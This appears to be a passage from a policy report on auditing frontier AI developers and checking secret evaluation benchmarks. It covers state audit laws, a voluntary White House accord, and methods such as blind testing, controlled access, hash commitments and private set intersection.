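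Access is a more basic form of dependence. Evaluators generally need an invitation to see unreleased models, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about being invited again. METR has published unwelcome findings and kept working with developers, which is mildly reassuring. But a list of completed evaluations can't show how often companies turned evaluators away or offered terms so restrictive that the evaluators declined.

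CAISI, a government tester, renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, so the terms of its access can change with the administration's priorities.

Former and future jobs can also compromise an auditor. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts, described in the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law replaces these two limits with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The general ban gives auditors more freedom in a field with few qualified people, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed period.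 An auditor who hopes to work for the company next year also has a reason to be lenient.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what the public sees

| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, with criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The criteria |
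| California AB 1405 | Enacted, with a registry due by 1 January 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | Information about registered auditors |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | The company | No commitment to publish findings |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require an independent audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but the final laws left it out. The Illinois requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same revenue and computing thresholds as in California. It takes effect in 2028, which MultiState points out gives the field about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

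Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. One requirement is that the developer follow its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean audit. But the same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably compare a published test result with the developer's records. The law doesn't require the auditor to run any tests.

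To protect trade secrets or security, developers may require an auditor to work on site and may limit note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for a document about making a pathogen, but they would seriously hinder checking an evaluation, because an auditor who can't copy a file of results can't easily recalculate the score.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests officials may sometimes get the full text. The law also requires the report to include the people and methods involved in the audit, which should help readers judge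 how thorough it was.

California's SB 813 deals with the auditors themselves and is the closest of these measures to laboratory accreditation. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. An earlier version, which an Assembly committee considered in July, was about a new state commission on AI safety standards, according to the title of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

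Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives them one possible incentive. In a lawsuit over harm, a court can treat an audit done to an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The organisations must report to the agency and the Legislature each year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding or governance, but they don't have to report their findings on particular models.

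AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in California to register from 2029, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct. Auditors give their report to the company they audited, and CalMatters mentions no duty to publish it. Registration should make bad auditors easier to trace, but it is weaker evidence of competence than designation under SB 813.

The White House accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

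The third layer is worded narrowly. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A monitoring system that catches half of all dangerous behaviour could be operating as its designers intended. The outsider's findings go to the board committee. Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

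Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from a stricter rule. Under the accord, each company can pick an auditor with whatever qualifications it thinks sufficient. Still, the signatories have accepted in principle that an outsider should check each company's controls, and they acknowledge in the accord that turning the steps into law may later make sense. A new federal task force, created on 4 October, was also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

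A federal law could also replace the Illinois audits. Illinois lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if those rules require comparable independent audits. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can follow a model's development more closely than visiting testers can. How useful they are will depend on who picks them, how long they stay and whether they can publish without permission. The three-week exercise at OpenAI gives some idea of what people with close access can find.

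### Why some tests stay secret

Evaluators keep tests secret for three main reasons, and each calls for a different kind of reviewer. If the worry is contamination, any trustworthy person can read the questions as long as the questions stay out of training data. Hazardous material, such as instructions for making a toxin, requires reviewers with suitable security arrangements. Trade secrets require reviewers who don't work for a competitor.

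The reasons for secrecy also expire at different times. A benchmark that everyone has stopped using no longer needs protection from contamination, so its owner could publish it and let outsiders check the old scores. A commercially valuable prompt may be worthless within a year, while dangerous instructions can stay dangerous for decades. An evaluator that states its reason for secrecy could therefore often also give a date when it will publish the test.

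Until then, outsiders have to use other methods. US agencies that withhold data must already run robustness checks, but they run these checks themselves.

### How outsiders can check a secret test

**Blind test data.** NIST set up its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) in July 2026 as a neutral host for tests. A data provider supplies an unpublished dataset and a task, and a model provider submits a model. NIST then runs the model on the data, which the developer has had no chance to train on. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government material.

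AITE is still very small, having launched with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety, but none of these tasks obviously measures whether a model is dangerous. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The design is promising for official evaluations because a single host scores everyone the same way. Its main weakness is that blind data can still contain wrong answers, as FrontierMath did.

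With **controlled access**, reviewers read the questions, answers and logs under agreed restrictions, perhaps on the owner's premises. METR saw Anthropic's redacted passages this way, and the method could work as well for CAISI's private benchmarks. Reviewers can apply expert judgement to anything they are shown, but everyone else has to trust them.

**Privacy-preserving computation.** In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data across organisations. The aim is to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The agreement covers OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying them, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*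 explains.

Typically, the researcher writes a program using made-up data in the same format as the real data. The owner inspects the program, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. The researcher might learn that a model answered 61% of the organic chemistry questions correctly without seeing any of them. The owner can refuse to run a program that would reveal too much, but could also refuse in order to hide an embarrassing mistake. The announcement describes only planned research, so it isn't yet evidence that the approach works for frontier AI evaluations.

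A tester can commit to its questions, settings and scoring rules before it runs any tests. Otherwise it could try several set-ups and report only the result it likes best. If it ran ten equally good set-ups, each with an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average.

The tester can make this commitment without revealing the questions by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file that contains them. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the questions. If the file is short, the tester should add some random text so that outsiders can't guess the contents and check their guess against the hash. A reviewer who later sees the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches. CAISI could have published such a hash when it fixed its list of benchmarks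 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### One secret benchmark under each arrangement

Suppose an agency has a secret benchmark of 400 chemistry questions. It reports that model A scored 62% and model B scored 55%. Three things are wrong with the comparison:

- The answer key is wrong on 30 questions.
- Model B had half of model A's token budget.
- 40 of the questions were in model A's training data.

The leak alone could account for much of the gap. Model A got 248 answers right. If these included all 40 leaked questions, it got 208 of the other 360 right, or about 58%. If model B scored 55% on those 360, as it did on the whole test, model A's lead would be about 3 points instead of 7.

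| What the reviewer has | Wrong answers | Unequal budgets | Leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published summary | Can't find them | Visible only if the agency reports the budgets | Can't find them |
| A blind test by a neutral host | Stay in the test unless the host checks the answers | Avoided if the host gives both models the same budget | Old leaks remain, but the host can prevent new ones |
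| Controlled access to questions and logs | Can find them by checking a sample | Visible in the logs | Hard to find without the training data |
| Privacy-preserving computation | Hard to find without reading the questions | Can find them if the system includes the logs | Can count close copies if the developer takes part |
| Methods fixed in advance | Can't find them | Visible if the reviewer can compare the plan with the logs | Can't find them |

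With controlled access, a chemist wouldn't need to check every question. Checking all 400 would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. A random sample of 40 would take about 13 hours and have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer, with three expected on average. If the chemist found three, the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark's error rate would run from about 2% to 20%. That would be enough to show that the answer key needed work, but not how badly the errors had distorted the scores.

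Checking for leaked questions is a better job for software. The agency and the developer don't want to show each other the test questions and training data they hold, but a technique called private set intersection can count the items the two collections share without revealing the rest. Its simplest form finds only exact matches, so the agency and developer would have to break their text into short passages first, and they would probably still miss reworded questions. The developer could also leave files out of the comparison, though an auditor with access to its records might notice.

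Fixing the methods in advance would help a reviewer check the budgets. If the agency's plan gave both models the same budget, the reviewer could see from the logs that the agency had departed from it. If the plan specified unequal budgets, the reviewer would know they were intended and could ask why. A matching hash would not show that the answer key was correct, because the agency could have committed to a key with the same 30 mistakes.

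A reviewer would need both controlled access and a private comparison against the training data to have a good chance of finding all three problems. Controlled access would also let the chemist judge whether the questions were relevant to the agency's claims. If the agency had described the scores as a measure of chemical weapons risk but most of the questions were about naming compounds, the chemist could report that without publishing any questions.
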